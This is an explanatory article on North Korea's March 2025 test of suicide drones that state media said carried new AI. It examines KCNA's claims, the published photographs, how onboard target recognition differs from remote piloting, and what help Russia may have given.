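# Kim Jong Un's inspection of AI-equipped suicide drones in March 2025

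## What North Korea announced and showed

On 25 and 26 March 2025, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un visited two of the country's weapons research organisations and watched a test of suicide drones. The state-run Korean Central News Agency (KCNA) announced the visit on 27 March and published photographs of it. According to KCNA, the drones carried "new artificial intelligence", and Kim wanted uncrewed equipment and AI to come first in modernising the armed forces.

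A suicide drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself by flying into its target. *North Korea's Kim oversees test of new 'suicide drones'* (AFP, 2025) describes it as effectively a guided missile. Most other combat drones fire missiles from a distance. Soldiers and analysts also call suicide drones loitering munitions because they can typically wait in the air until someone locates a specific target, then dive (*North Korea's Kim Jong Un oversees tests of 'suicide drones'*, Reuters, published by KSL). They cost much less than the tanks they can destroy, and armies have used them widely in Ukraine and the Middle East.

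The first of the two organisations was the Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Complex, which is probably not a single site, despite its name. *North Korean Strategic UAV Activity at Panghyon Airbase* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as an organisation under the Munitions Industry Department, with an unknown number of institutes and factories below it. The second was an electronic warfare research group, which works on jamming and on gathering intelligence from enemy signals. KCNA dated the visit to Tuesday and Wednesday, the 25th and 26th, but some accounts give different dates. AFP put the tests on Thursday the 27th, the day of publication, and The Korea Daily, in *North Korea unveils AI-powered suicide drones during Kim Jong-un's inspection*, dated the state-media report to the 26th.

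Everything public about the tests comes from the North Korean state. No outsider watched them, the government supplied the pictures to the foreign press, and the party newspaper *Rodong Sinmun* and state television carried the same account. The Washington Post cautioned in *North Korea claims to have made 'suicide attack drones' that use AI* (2025) that the claims had not been independently confirmed. CSIS locates the flight of a large reconnaissance drone at Panghyon Airbase, in the north-west, but could not establish whether the suicide drones flew there too.

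### KCNA's statement

The Chinese state agency Xinhua followed KCNA's text and order closely in *DPRK top leader guides work on unmanned tech, electronic warfare* (2025). Kim first learned about reconnaissance and suicide drones that an institute and several enterprises under the Complex had newly developed and were already producing, then watched the performance test. KCNA claimed the test had proved that the reconnaissance drone could track and monitor "different strategic targets" and enemy troops on land and at sea. It also claimed the test had shown the suicide drones' striking capability, for use in "various tactical attack missions".

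KCNA's claim about AI takes up part of one sentence, in which the agency said Kim "made an important evaluation" of a reconnaissance drone that now performed better than before and of suicide drones "with the introduction of new artificial intelligence". Other translations are similar. NK News, a specialist news service on North Korea, has drones "incorporating" new AI technology, and CSIS has drones "to which new artificial intelligence was applied". None of the three versions contains a description of what the AI does. KCNA's wording would fit AI that steers the drone, recognises a tank or helps with navigation.

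After the test, Kim agreed to a plan "for expanding the production capacity". KCNA gave no figures and, as The Washington Post pointed out, no date.

Most headlines picked up the statement that "unmanned equipment and artificial intelligence should be top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces. Reuters, in *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, printed it as a direct quotation from Kim. In the passage that CSIS reproduces, however, the sentence continues with "he stressed that it is important", which makes it reported speech. It is safer to treat it as the state editors' summary of what Kim wanted than as his own words. The statement prioritises uncrewed equipment and AI together, as a single field, and KCNA did not rank that field against nuclear weapons or missiles.

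The same passage contains the call for a long-term state plan to speed up "the work to use intelligent drones". KCNA justified the plan by saying that other countries were competing ever harder to make such drones a major means of military power. The plan is the most consequential item for judging North Korea's intentions, since it would commit factories and budgets for years, but it is also the vaguest. According to The Korea Daily, Kim set tasks for both research organisations, but state media did not disclose them.

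The rest of the statement was about the electronic warfare group. Kim looked at its new equipment for reconnaissance, intelligence gathering, jamming and attack, and expressed "great satisfaction" that production of the jamming and attack systems had begun. KCNA did not link this equipment to the suicide drones or AI.

The large news agencies all worked from this one text but reported it slightly differently. Yonhap, the South Korean agency, led with a radar plane visible in the photographs and quoted the AI sentence in full, so readers could see which drones it covered. The Korea Times published Yonhap's report as *N. Korea releases photos of what appears to be airborne control aircraft* (2025). Reuters led with the suicide drones but wrote in its own summary that Kim wanted "unmanned control" to be a priority. KCNA's term was unmanned equipment, whereas "control" suggests a machine that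 works without an operator. AFP also attributed AI to the reconnaissance drones, which the sentence in KCNA's English text does not support. The Associated Press (AP) used the most careful wording of the four, crediting the drones with "unspecified" AI capabilities in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *North Korea sent 3,000 more troops to Russia, according to South's assessment* (2025).

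### The photographs

In KCNA's pictures of the attack drones, a fixed-wing drone approaches a tank-shaped target, and the next image shows flames. *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (2025), by analysts at 38 North, a website devoted to North Korea, identifies the aircraft as one of two models with X-shaped wings. A burst of gas launches the smaller model from a tube, and a small rocket helps launch the larger one from a rail. State media blurred some of the images, possibly to hide technical details, and released no video of the small drones, in March or at any earlier test. According to 38 North, such pictures typically show the approach and the explosion but not the damage. The two stills also don't show whether a person or a program was steering the drone.

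Another photograph shows a quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors, dropping a munition onto a tank. Unlike a suicide drone, it can fly home after releasing its charge. A quadcopter more than a metre across stands behind Kim in one of the pictures. 38 North has not identified who made these quadcopters and says North Korea may have bought them abroad. The phrase about AI referred to suicide drones, so there is no reason to apply it to the quadcopters.

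The large aircraft parked near Kim was a modified version of the already known Saetbyol-4 ("Morning Star 4"), a reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of about 35 metres that closely resembles the American RQ-4 Global Hawk. 38 North found a new optical window under the nose, new panels on both sides that might collect electronic signals, and changes to the wings. Radio Free Asia, in *North Korea unveils its first airborne radar, AI-powered suicide drones* (2025), described the wings as longer and narrower than before. The drone flew with its wheels down during the visit, according to Kadidal's report for the defence publisher Janes, *North Korea shows progress in AWACS, reconnaissance UAV programmes*. CSIS judges that the Saetbyol-4 copies the look of the American airframe but lacks comparable sensors and communications, while 38 North cannot tell whether anything is behind the optical windows.

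The fourth item, which KCNA's text did not mention, was an early-warning aircraft, a crewed plane with a large radar on its back that can detect aircraft and ships at long range. Kim appears on its steps and in its cabin. North Korea had converted it from an Il-76, a Russian-made cargo plane. The work began at Pyongyang's airport in October 2023, and analysts followed it on satellite images. Army Recognition, in *North Korea tests first IL-76 early warning aircraft to extend surveillance* (2025), counted at least seven operator consoles inside, facing a large wall display. An airborne radar can see behind the mountains that block North Korea's ground stations, but a single plane cannot keep watch around the clock.

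Yonhap presumed that KCNA left the early-warning aircraft out of its text because North Korea had needed foreign help to build it. KCNA may still have referred to it indirectly when it quoted Kim on "special means developed with up-to-date technology" that would help to monitor threats and collect intelligence. Kadidal thinks this means the aircraft, while Xinhua places it among the products of the electronic warfare group. Both readings are possible, and neither concerns the suicide drones.

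Some of the first reports confused the early-warning aircraft with the drones. *Kim observes tests of North Korea's new reconnaissance and attack drones* (2025), an early version of AP's report run by CTV News, called the aircraft "a large reconnaissance drone"; a later version distinguished the two. At a briefing, the spokesman for South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff called the aircraft bulky and easy to intercept, and suggested that some of its parts were Russian. The Washington Post applied both remarks to "the drone", although he was not describing the AI-equipped weapons.

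### The drone programme before March 2025

North Korea's interest in uncrewed aircraft goes back to the 1970s, when American reconnaissance drones flew along its coasts. CSIS dates the first North Korean-designed drone to 1997. The history is better documented from around 2011. According to a Yonhap report that 38 North cites, North Korea bought several MQM-107D Streakers that year, apparently from Syria. These are American-made target drones for training air defence crews. A large attack drone appeared in a Pyongyang parade in April 2012, and many observers took it for a copy of the Streaker. CSIS rejects this because the North Korean aircraft had a shorter, wider fuselage, a longer wingspan and a different engine mounting.

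The drones that South Koreans found crashed near the border in 2014 were much simpler. These fixed-wing aircraft, some apparently Chinese, followed a pre-programmed path and took pictures with ordinary digital cameras. Even crude drones could be hard to stop, however. In December 2022 North Korea sent five across the border, and one reached Seoul and entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office. South Korea scrambled fighter jets and attack helicopters but failed to bring any down, as Corrado, Alexandre and Ponomarenko recount in *North Korea's Deadly Drone Bonanza Is Coming to a Peninsula Near You* (2025).

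Kim put drones on the list of advanced weapons that a party congress adopted in 2021. North Korea first showed results in July 2023, when it displayed the Saetbyol-4 and the smaller, missile-carrying Saetbyol-9 at an arms exhibition in Pyongyang, with Russia's defence minister as the guest. It also flew both drones over the capital that month.

On 24 August 2024, Kim watched at least four types of suicide drone fly, and one photograph showed a white drone with X-shaped wings hitting a mock-up of the K-2, South Korea's main battle tank. Seoul's Unification Ministry said it was the first time North Korea had unveiled such weapons. Reuters reported that Kim was already urging researchers to work on AI for the drones, and an AFP report published by the Kyiv Post quoted KCNA on "proactively introducing artificial intelligence technology into the development of drones". KCNA's phrase could mean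 using AI to design drones as well as putting it on board. AP's story, *North Korean leader supervises test of 'suicide drones'* on ABC News, omitted Kim's call for AI, which may be why some later coverage treats AI as new in 2025.

At the next test, on 14 November 2024, a drone struck what looked like a BMW saloon car, and Kim ordered "full-scale mass production" as early as possible. His reasons were that drones are cheap, their production lines are simple, and armies keep finding new uses for them, according to Yonhap's report *N. Korea's Kim orders mass production of suicide attack drones* in The Korea Times (2024). Later that month, North Korea displayed at least six small attack drones, from the series state media later named Kumsong, at another arms exhibition in Pyongyang.

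Much of the March 2025 announcement was familiar. Kim had watched suicide drones hit a mock tank before, and had demanded more of them four months earlier. The early-warning aircraft, the altered Saetbyol-4 and the call for a long-term state plan for intelligent drones were new to the public. In August 2024, AI was something Kim wanted from the researchers, but seven months later KCNA presented it as a feature of drones that had flown and hit their targets. KCNA had also said that the drones in both 2024 tests followed preset routes to their targets. The agencies that relayed its March statement repeated the AI claim but didn't include a similar description of how the drones reached their targets.

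## What AI on a suicide drone would do, and what the evidence shows

An attack by a suicide drone has five stages: launch, navigation to the target area, search, target selection, and terminal guidance, which is the steering in the last seconds before impact. A human pilot can do most of this by radio while watching the drone's camera feed. The drone can also follow a route entered before take-off, or use onboard target recognition, which is software that finds or follows a target in the camera image without a human steering. Many drones could combine these three methods, so a claim that a drone has AI may refer to most of the flight or only the end of it.

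### The stages of an attack flight

Launch is much the same in every case. Soldiers set up the tube or rail and send the drone off, and AI adds little.

Navigating a drone remotely takes a pilot's continuous attention, perhaps for a long flight. An autopilot can instead follow a pre-set route, steering from one stored position to the next, usually using satellite signals. This is old technology that needs no AI, and the simple North Korean drones that South Koreans found in 2014 already flew this way. If satellite signals fail, image software can help by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

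The methods differ more once the drone arrives. A pilot looks around for vehicles and decides which one to attack. A drone on a pre-set route does not search. It flies to a place that a planner chose before launch and hits whatever is there. Recognition software compares shapes in the image with examples from its training and marks those that resemble, say, a tank. Then either a person or the software picks one of the marked objects.

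In the final dive, a pilot keeps the target in the middle of the screen until the picture cuts out. A drone guided only by stored coordinates dives at that location. An image tracker, a simpler form of onboard recognition, follows one object from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course as the object moves.

### Jamming and the last seconds

A drone pilot depends on two radio signals, the commands sent to the drone and the video sent back. An enemy can jam either one. The connection also tends to weaken near the end of an attack, when the drone descends behind hills or buildings. The Washington Times (2025) wrote on the day of KCNA's announcement that the purpose of onboard AI is to remove the need for a remote-control link that an enemy can jam.

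A drone on a pre-set route doesn't need a link to a pilot, but a jammer can still interfere with the satellite signals that keep it on course. North Korea has itself jammed GPS signals in South Korea, affecting several ships and dozens of civilian aircraft, according to AFP. A tracker that works from the camera image alone needs neither a pilot's link nor satellite signals.

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any North Korean drone. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link to the pilot 600 metres from a vehicle that is crossing its path at 10 metres per second. The drone needs 600 ÷ 30 = 20 seconds to reach the place where the pilot last saw the vehicle, and in that time the vehicle travels 20 × 10 = 200 metres. A drone that dives at the stored coordinates misses by 200 metres, while one with an image tracker can keep turning towards the vehicle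 and may hit it.

The tracker may also fail if the vehicle drives under trees or into smoke, or passes close to another one that looks the same. If the vehicle turns and drives straight away from the drone, the gap closes at 20 metres per second, and the software has to track it for 30 seconds instead of 20.

If the vehicle is parked, however, a drone can hit it using accurate stored coordinates, and so can a skilled pilot with a working link. Observers therefore cannot tell from a successful strike on a stationary target which method the drone used.

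### When a drone counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that follows a target a human has chosen does not meet this definition. If a pilot marks a tank on the screen and the link then fails, the drone finishes the attack alone, but a person selected the tank and decided to attack it. A drone that flies a pre-set route without human control after launch also falls outside the definition, because a person chose the point of impact in advance.

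A drone that soldiers send into an area to attack any tank its software recognises meets the definition. It might carry the same camera and much of the same software as the drone with the tracker. The distinction can also become unclear in use. If a tracker loses the marked tank in smoke and picks up another one nearby, the software has in effect selected the second target, although nobody intended it to.

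KCNA's claim could be true even if North Korea has no autonomous weapon, because a working image tracker would justify the phrase "new artificial intelligence".

### Onboard recognition in Ukraine

Experience from Ukraine suggests that people still do much of the work. Nover's spring 2025 article for GZERO Media, *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*, drew on an interview with Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian defence adviser now at CSIS. It reported that AI-powered drones were handling 80% of strikes, but Bondar stressed that humans were still needed in the loop and that "killer robots" were a long way off.

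The 80% figure is second-hand, and "AI-powered" can cover anything from help with steering to recognizing targets, so it does not show the share of strikes in which a machine chose the target. The figure is most consistent with Bondar's caution if software mostly assists with attacks that a person has begun, for example by holding a target during the final approach.

Armies want this help because there are so many drones in the war. A paper from the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, puts Ukraine's supply at 800,000 drones in 2023 and four million in 2025, with a goal of about eight million for 2026. It is hard to train skilled pilots at the same pace, and a drone that can finish its own attack requires less of its pilot. The same paper describes North Korea as trying to combine its drones with AI using what it learned in Ukraine, which means the work is under way, not that the weapon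 is finished.

### What the pictures can prove

The two stills of the March 2025 strike fit remote piloting, pre-set coordinates and onboard recognition equally well.

Remote piloting would have been easy on a state test range, where nobody was trying to jam the signal. North Korea's own record best supports preset coordinates, since KCNA said the drones in both 2024 tests followed preset routes. The only direct evidence of onboard recognition is KCNA's written claim. The pictures from March look much like those from 2024, and they would look the same if engineers had added no AI.

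Martyn Williams, who analysed the published images for 38 North after another test in September 2025, could tell little from them about the drones' performance. State media had still released no video of the small attack drones. Even television reports on the tests used stills, which Williams describes as common practice when the state wants to reveal little about a technology. Many pictures show launches, so the drones do appear to fly, but their range and payload cannot be estimated from the images. At least one of the target vehicles was clearly made partly of wood. Wood burns easily, so pictures of the strike show little about what the charge would do to armour. The target was probably also standing still, in which case it could not have tested a tracker properly.

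Williams considers it a mistake to assume that the drones are only for show. North Korea has repeatedly improved weapons that started out crude.

KCNA introduced the name Kumsong for the small attack drones when it reported on their September 18 test. AFP, in a report published by CP24, described pictures of a drone taking off and then destroying a target. KCNA praised the drones' "excellent combat effectiveness", and Kim ordered rapid development of the "newly-introduced" AI technology. AFP took this as an order for more research into the possible use of AI, but KCNA's wording could also mean that the AI was already on board and needed improvement. In either case, Kim was asking for further development of a technology that KCNA had presented in March as a feature of tested weapons.

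One report seems to contradict 38 North about video. In Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, an October 2025 article from the JoongAng newspaper group, Seo Ji-eun wrote that North Korea had for the first time released "unblurred footage" of the drones striking mock-ups of American armoured vehicles. According to Seo, experts took this as a sign of confidence in the drones' accuracy. If "footage" means video, this conflicts with Williams's finding about the same test, but Seo more likely meant photographs. The Kyiv Independent's *North Korea has new AI suicide drone, early-warning system, state media claims* used the word that way when it captioned a KCNA image from March 2025 as "purported footage". The novelty in September would then be that state media left the pictures unblurred, whereas The Korea Daily had noted blurring in March. The state still chose which pictures to release, and they leave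 out any misses.

Williams's finding about video extends only to September 2025. In November 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. published Krogager's article *Her er Nordkoreas nye dronehær* (2026) with a video about North Korea's drone exhibition the month before. The exhibition came with a live demonstration, and *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News, has a photograph of Kim watching it on monitors. Cameras were therefore running, but the pictures on the monitors could have come from a drone or from a camera on the ground. AP noted that independent journalists had no access and that nobody could verify the images.

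KCNA's photographs from that day again include what looks like a drone crashing into a military vehicle and exploding. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes mock targets shaped like South Korean K9 howitzers, American M1 Abrams-type tanks and radar vehicles. This mix of targets would suit a test of recognition software, since a drone could have to find the tank among the other vehicles. The pictures do not establish that anyone ran such a test, and models of enemy equipment are also useful for propaganda. Analysts cited in the report concluded only that North Korea intended the weapons for use against South Korean and US forces.

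Better evidence would be an unbroken recording from the drone's own camera, with a moving target and some proof that no pilot was steering. Foreign engineers could learn even more from the electronics of a captured drone.

### What analysts made of the AI claim

Expert comment in March 2025 dealt mostly with the radar plane and Russian help. The Washington Times, for example, quoted an unnamed expert on whether better North Korean surveillance might make the peninsula more stable, but offered no expert judgement on the drones' software. Named analysts assessed the AI claim only half a year later, after the Kumsong test, so their assessments do not independently confirm what flew in March.

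Korea Daily collected four views on what the AI might do. The most specific came from Yu Yong-weon, a member of the South Korean parliament's defence committee, who thought the drones "likely have rudimentary AI that memorizes and studies target shapes". Yu was describing technically modest software that has learned what certain vehicles look like and uses this to strike precisely.

Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state-funded research body in Seoul, went much further and spoke of an upgrade that enables fully autonomous strikes. He also noted larger warheads and better optical guidance, and took the changes together as signs of Russian collaboration. An analyst might infer a bigger warhead or a new camera from photographs, but full autonomy would not be visible in them because it is a property of software. According to Seo, Hong also dates the changes from March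 2023, 17 months before North Korea first showed its suicide drones in public, so it is unclear which earlier drones he was using for comparison. In AFP's report on the September test, he had already listed "autonomous mission execution" among the reasons for concern, without distinguishing between flying a stored route and selecting a target.

Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, saw the Kumsong drones as a move from imitation to "independent sophistication" and believed that North Korea's uncrewed weapons were entering an "AI integration phase". This judgement about the programme's direction would hold even if engineers had only begun to install simple software, so it does not help establish what the drones did in a particular test.

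Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at the American research organisation RAND, said it was unclear how far people or AI had flown the drones, and thought it "quite possible that a mixture of the two was used". His caution is well founded, because a pilot who flies to the target and then hands over to a tracker would produce the same pictures that KCNA published. North Korea could then truthfully say the drone used AI, even though a human had made the important decision. Bennett also doubted that the country could obtain enough electronics under sanctions to build such drones in large numbers.

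The word "autonomy" can mislead. North Korean state media stressed the autonomy of a rocket system that the army tested in January 2026. South Korean military experts took this to mean that the weapon could resist jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). A rocket can hold its course without outside signals and still go only where its crew aimed it. If state media use the word the same way for drones, it may refer to navigation.

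After the October 2026 exhibition, Park Su-chan (2026), in *북한 스텔스 무인기까지 공개…자폭드론 수백대, 실전 능력은?*, a column in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, questioned whether North Korea's drone technology was good enough for combat. Kim meanwhile said that using high-level AI in uncrewed weapons should be a top priority, much as he had a year and a half earlier.

### Research, chips and training data

North Korea has people who can work on such software. 38 North's February 2026 article *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* traces the country's AI work to industrial automation, which was meant to make up for shortages of labour and materials. It also describes a newer unit, Research Center 227, under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence service. North Korea is reportedly setting up such units near the universities that train its programmers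 and hackers. The article does not connect the centre with drones.

Some expertise comes from abroad. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false identities, and some specifically seek AI jobs, where they can learn and steal their employer's technology. One worker interviewed with an AI company and drew interest from roughly 20 others with AI openings on the same day. According to the article, North Korea also habitually uses open-source code with few changes. This matters for drones because image recognition is a mature field with a great deal of public research, so North Korea would not have to invent it. On military uses, the article says only that North Korea is experimenting with autonomous systems and suicide drones, and that some of this work is still at an early stage.

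Doubts about North Korea's ability to develop AI usually concern hardware. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* cites difficulties with high-performance hardware, internet access and international exchange. Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, argues in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), written for The Diplomat and reposted by QOSHE, that export controls keep the country from buying enough advanced graphics processors for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. North Korea is also short of electricity. In 2024 it generated only 4.2% as much as South Korea, which Vu considers too little to power the necessary data centres.

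This is a strong argument against an army-wide AI system but a weak one against a tracker on a drone. Software that recognises a few types of vehicle needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a large language model needs, and it doesn't need a data centre running while the drone is flying. Vu's own recommendation is consistent with this, since he considers the tactical level the safest place for North Korea to use AI for now.

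Training data may be the more serious limit. Vu expects North Korea to train its target identification on battlefield data from Ukraine, as far as Russia is willing to share it, and warns that the software will be biased towards that front's trench warfare. A war in Korea would involve different terrain and some different vehicles. Software that does well on a mock-up in an open field can still miss a camouflaged tank on a wooded hillside or mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. A tracker avoids part of this problem because a person identifies the target and the software only has to follow it for a few seconds. Given what is publicly known about North Korea's resources, a simple tracker is plausible. A drone that could reliably pick its own targets in battle would be a much greater achievement, and North Korea has published no evidence of one.

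## What Russia may have supplied

North Korea began sending Russia ammunition in September 2023 and soldiers about a year later. When Kim inspected new weapons in March 2025, many observers wondered whether Russia had supplied technology in return. On the day of KCNA's announcement, a South Korean military spokesman raised the possibility that the early-warning aircraft contained Russian parts. Some news reports applied his remark to the drones instead.

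### The South Korean briefing

On 27 March, Colonel Lee Sung-jun, spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military still had to assess whether "the modified early warning aircraft" worked normally and was useful, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times. Asked about Russian technology, he said the plane's internal components and equipment were probably linked to Russia. North Korea already owned the aircraft before converting it.

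Reuters' video service published the briefing under the headline *North Korea's AI suicide drones need further evaluation, South's military says* (2025), but the text below it applies the need for evaluation only to the early-warning aircraft. AP made a similar mistake in an early version of its story, carried by ABC News, in which Lee comments on a "new reconnaissance drone" and thinks North Korea may be exaggerating what it can do. In the later version in the Los Angeles Times, the same comments refer to the early-warning aircraft, and Lee says only that its capabilities have yet to be proven.

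None of these reports includes a remark by Lee about the attack drones, so his briefing is not evidence that the drones had Russian parts or that Seoul doubted they worked.

### Parts and equipment

No outside laboratory has published an examination of a North Korean suicide drone, so there is no public list of its components. In the later version of AP's report, experts name drones among the technologies North Korea might seek from Russia.

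*Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), contains the most detailed public list of Russian deliveries. Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the team in October 2024. It continues the work of a UN expert panel whose mandate ended on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed an extension (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

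The MSMT's first report covers January 2024 to April 2025, which includes the drone test. Its section on Russian transfers lists short-range air defence systems, at least one Pantsir vehicle (a mobile system that can shoot down aircraft and drones), and electronic warfare systems that include jammers. Russia also gave North Korea data on how its ballistic missiles had performed, which improved their guidance. The list does not include drones or drone parts.

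The eleven governments want the sanctions enforced and had good reason to publicise a drone delivery if they knew of one. The lack of any mention of one is evidence against a large shipment before May 2025. It is much weaker evidence against the transfer of a crate of cameras or a set of drawings, which intelligence services could easily miss or might keep secret. Much of the section also relies on information from one unnamed member state.

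The list is more relevant to the electronic warfare part of Kim's visit. Russia had reportedly been sending jamming equipment by cargo plane since November 2024, along with knowledge of how to use it. In March 2025, Kim looked at new jammers at the electronic warfare research group. The MSMT does not connect these jammers to the Russian shipments, but the case for Russian help is stronger for them than for the suicide drones.

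### Designs

Fenix Insight's *North Korean one-way attack uncrewed aerial vehicles* distinguishes two types among the suicide drones that North Korea unveiled in August 2024, both resembling Israeli drones. One has an extended delta wing, like the Harop. The other is launched from a tube and has two sets of cross-shaped wings, like the Hero-400. The drone in the March 2025 strike photographs, with its X-shaped wings, looks like the tube-launched type.

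Analysts have also compared the tube-launched type with the Lancet, a Russian suicide drone used against Ukraine. But the Lancet and the Hero-400 are alike in form and function, as The War Zone's *North Korea Unveils Clones of Israeli Kamikaze Drones* points out. Iran has a drone that resembles both, as well as a Harop lookalike called the Omid. North Korean engineers could have based these shapes on Israeli, Iranian or Russian models.

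The War Zone considers outside help plausible and suggests that Iran could have recovered examples of the Israeli drones and passed them on. Theft is another possibility. In 2020, Israel's defence ministry detected a hacking group linked to North Korea sending fake job offers to employees of defence firms. The ministry claimed to have repelled the attacks, but some independent researchers believe they partly succeeded, according to Militarnyi's *North Korea Presents Launcher for Copies of Israeli Harop Kamikaze Drones*.

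Designers with the same requirements also tend to arrive at similar shapes. Cross-shaped wings can fold to fit a tube, and they let a drone turn sharply without banking first. A likeness may mean only that the engineers had seen pictures of the foreign model. The Saetbyol-4 closely resembles the American Global Hawk, but nobody takes that as evidence of American help.

These designs predate the March test by seven months. They also predate the deployment of North Korean soldiers to Russia, which began in October 2024, so if Russia supplied them in return for the troops, it did so in advance. Russia could instead have supplied them in return for ammunition, and the two countries had opportunities to exchange drawings. The treaty they signed in June 2024 provides for joint research and joint measures to strengthen their defences, according to RUSI's *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea’s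 Nuclear Weapons*. In August 2024, Kim Jong Sik, a senior official of the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees North Korea's drone complex, attended an arms forum in Moscow. The MSMT records the trip but no drone deal.

AFP cited experts in March 2025 who thought the attack drones could be a result of North Korea's alliance with Russia. A fuller AFP story that day, published by the Philippine news site Inquirer as *North Korea sent 3,000 more soldiers to Russia this year*, quotes Yang Moo-jin, president of the University of North Korean Studies. Yang thought Kim wanted the drones quickly because South Korean drones had allegedly flown over Pyongyang in 2024, though Seoul denied sending them, and because drones had attacked North Korean soldiers fighting for Russia. Yang said Russia has some of the necessary technology, so "we can assume" that North Korea sent troops partly to gain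 access to it. This is a reasonable view of what North Korea hoped to get, but Yang did not claim that Russia had delivered it.

Hong Min, by contrast, inferred Russian collaboration from changes to the drones. Even if he is right about the changes, North Korea could have made larger warheads on its own and bought better cameras elsewhere.

### Production technology

The most specific claim about Russian help with drones came more than two months after the March test. In The War Zone's *Russia Giving North Korea Shahed-136 Attack Drone Production Capability* on 7 June 2025, Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said the two countries had agreed to begin creating the capacity to build Geran and Garpiya drones in North Korea. The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, and the Garpiya is a similar Russian drone. Budanov did not mention AI, and when the interviewer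 asked how many drones were involved, he replied that the parties had "just agreed to start the organization of this production".

A Geran is a very different weapon from the small drones that Kim watched in March. A CSIS brief by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera (2026) describes the Geran as a cheap propeller-driven aircraft that carries a substantial warhead over hundreds of miles and is deadly against fixed targets. An early Russian version was about 3.5 metres long. From North Korea, such drones could reach any part of South Korea, and large numbers could exhaust its air defences. The tube-launched drones are for attacking vehicles and similar battlefield targets.

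Ukraine is fighting both Russia and North Korea, and benefits if South Korea and its allies see the partnership between the two as a direct threat. That gives Budanov a motive to publicise such an agreement, though it doesn't make his claim false. In the same interview, he said that Russian and North Korean specialists had made North Korea's KN-23 missile much more accurate. The MSMT had reported a similar improvement a week earlier, citing one of its member states. Ukraine is not a member, so this gives some support to his account of the missiles, but his claim about drones had no such support.

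Later sources have not settled the matter. In RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence* (2026), guest author John Hemmings writes that Russia was "actively supporting" North Korean production of Geran-class drones. He names no source and may have been repeating Budanov's claim. He also credits the 2024 defence deal with bringing newer computer-controlled machine tools into North Korea's arms industry. Such tools have many uses, but he links them to automated missile production and does not place any in a drone factory. He separately mentions new machine-tool capabilities at a university institute. He writes that North Korea is pursuing AI-assisted targeting, but does not say that Russia supplied the software.

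KCNA published photographs of Kim's visits to arms factories from 16 to 18 September 2026, showing rows of delta-winged attack drones. The Russian news site Lenta.ru called them similar to the Geran, citing The Korea Times, but also noted that they had small horizontal surfaces in front of the main wing, which the Harop has and the Geran does not. Eichner (2026), in *Inspired by Israel?*, therefore identified the aircraft as resembling the Harop. The photographs are good evidence that North Korea was building dozens of drones of a type it had shown since 2024, but they are no evidence of a Geran production line.

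That same week, fifteen months after Budanov's interview, the American defence commentator Bryen (2026) wrote in *Will Russian Drones Show Up in North Korea?* that nobody yet knew whether Russia would sell North Korea finished drones or whether North Korea would acquire the technology to make them.

North Koreans may also be learning production methods inside Russia. The main Geran factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow. According to Bryen, it started in 2023 by assembling kits from Iran and now makes its own airframes, engines and electronics. In its report of 16 September 2026 on North Korean labour abroad, the MSMT estimates that up to 25,000 North Koreans work in Russia's drone industry, including at Alabuga (summarised in The Insider, *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones*, 2026).

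The figure of 25,000 is hard to reconcile with the same report's estimate that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans in total were working in Russia at the end of 2025. Unless many more arrived in 2026, it would mean that most or even all of them were building drones. It is better read as an upper limit, as in Radio Svoboda's *На виробництві дронів у Росії можуть працювати до 25 тисяч працівників*, which says that up to 25,000 "may" work in drone production. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the number assigned to Alabuga at up to 12,000. In November 2026, il Giornale's *Costruiscono i droni di Putin* still treated a theft in Tatarstan as a clue to the "possible" presence of North Koreans at the plant.

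Victor Cha of CSIS and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute expect technicians to return from Alabuga with "invaluable lessons" from a mass-production line, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026). What the technicians learn will depend on their jobs. Someone who fits wings learns how to organise an assembly line but little about guidance. Knowing how to organise production may still be useful, since Bondar and Errera think the Geran stands out less for its technology than for how quickly Russia changes it, altering production within weeks in response to reports from the front.

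None of this can explain the drones Kim inspected in March 2025. The MSMT's first report lists 481 workers whom North Korea may have sent to Russia between December 2024 and February 2025, with 198 in construction, 283 in textiles and none mentioned in drone factories.

### Training and combat experience

Russian help with training is better documented and began before the March test. The MSMT states that Russian forces trained North Korean soldiers in artillery, drone operations and basic infantry tactics such as clearing trenches. More than 11,000 soldiers went to eastern Russia in late 2024 and from there to Kursk, a Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied. Some were at the front by December. The evidence for the drone training again comes from one unnamed member state, but Russia and North Korea both acknowledged the deployment in April 2025.

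The soldiers learned about drones partly by being attacked with them. By March 2025, South Korea's military estimated that about 4,000 of the original 11,000 had been killed or wounded, and the country's intelligence service blamed the losses partly on the soldiers' difficulty adapting to drones. According to ISDP (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, a memorial to North Korea's dead that Kim opened in Pyongyang in April 2026 bears more than 2,200 names.

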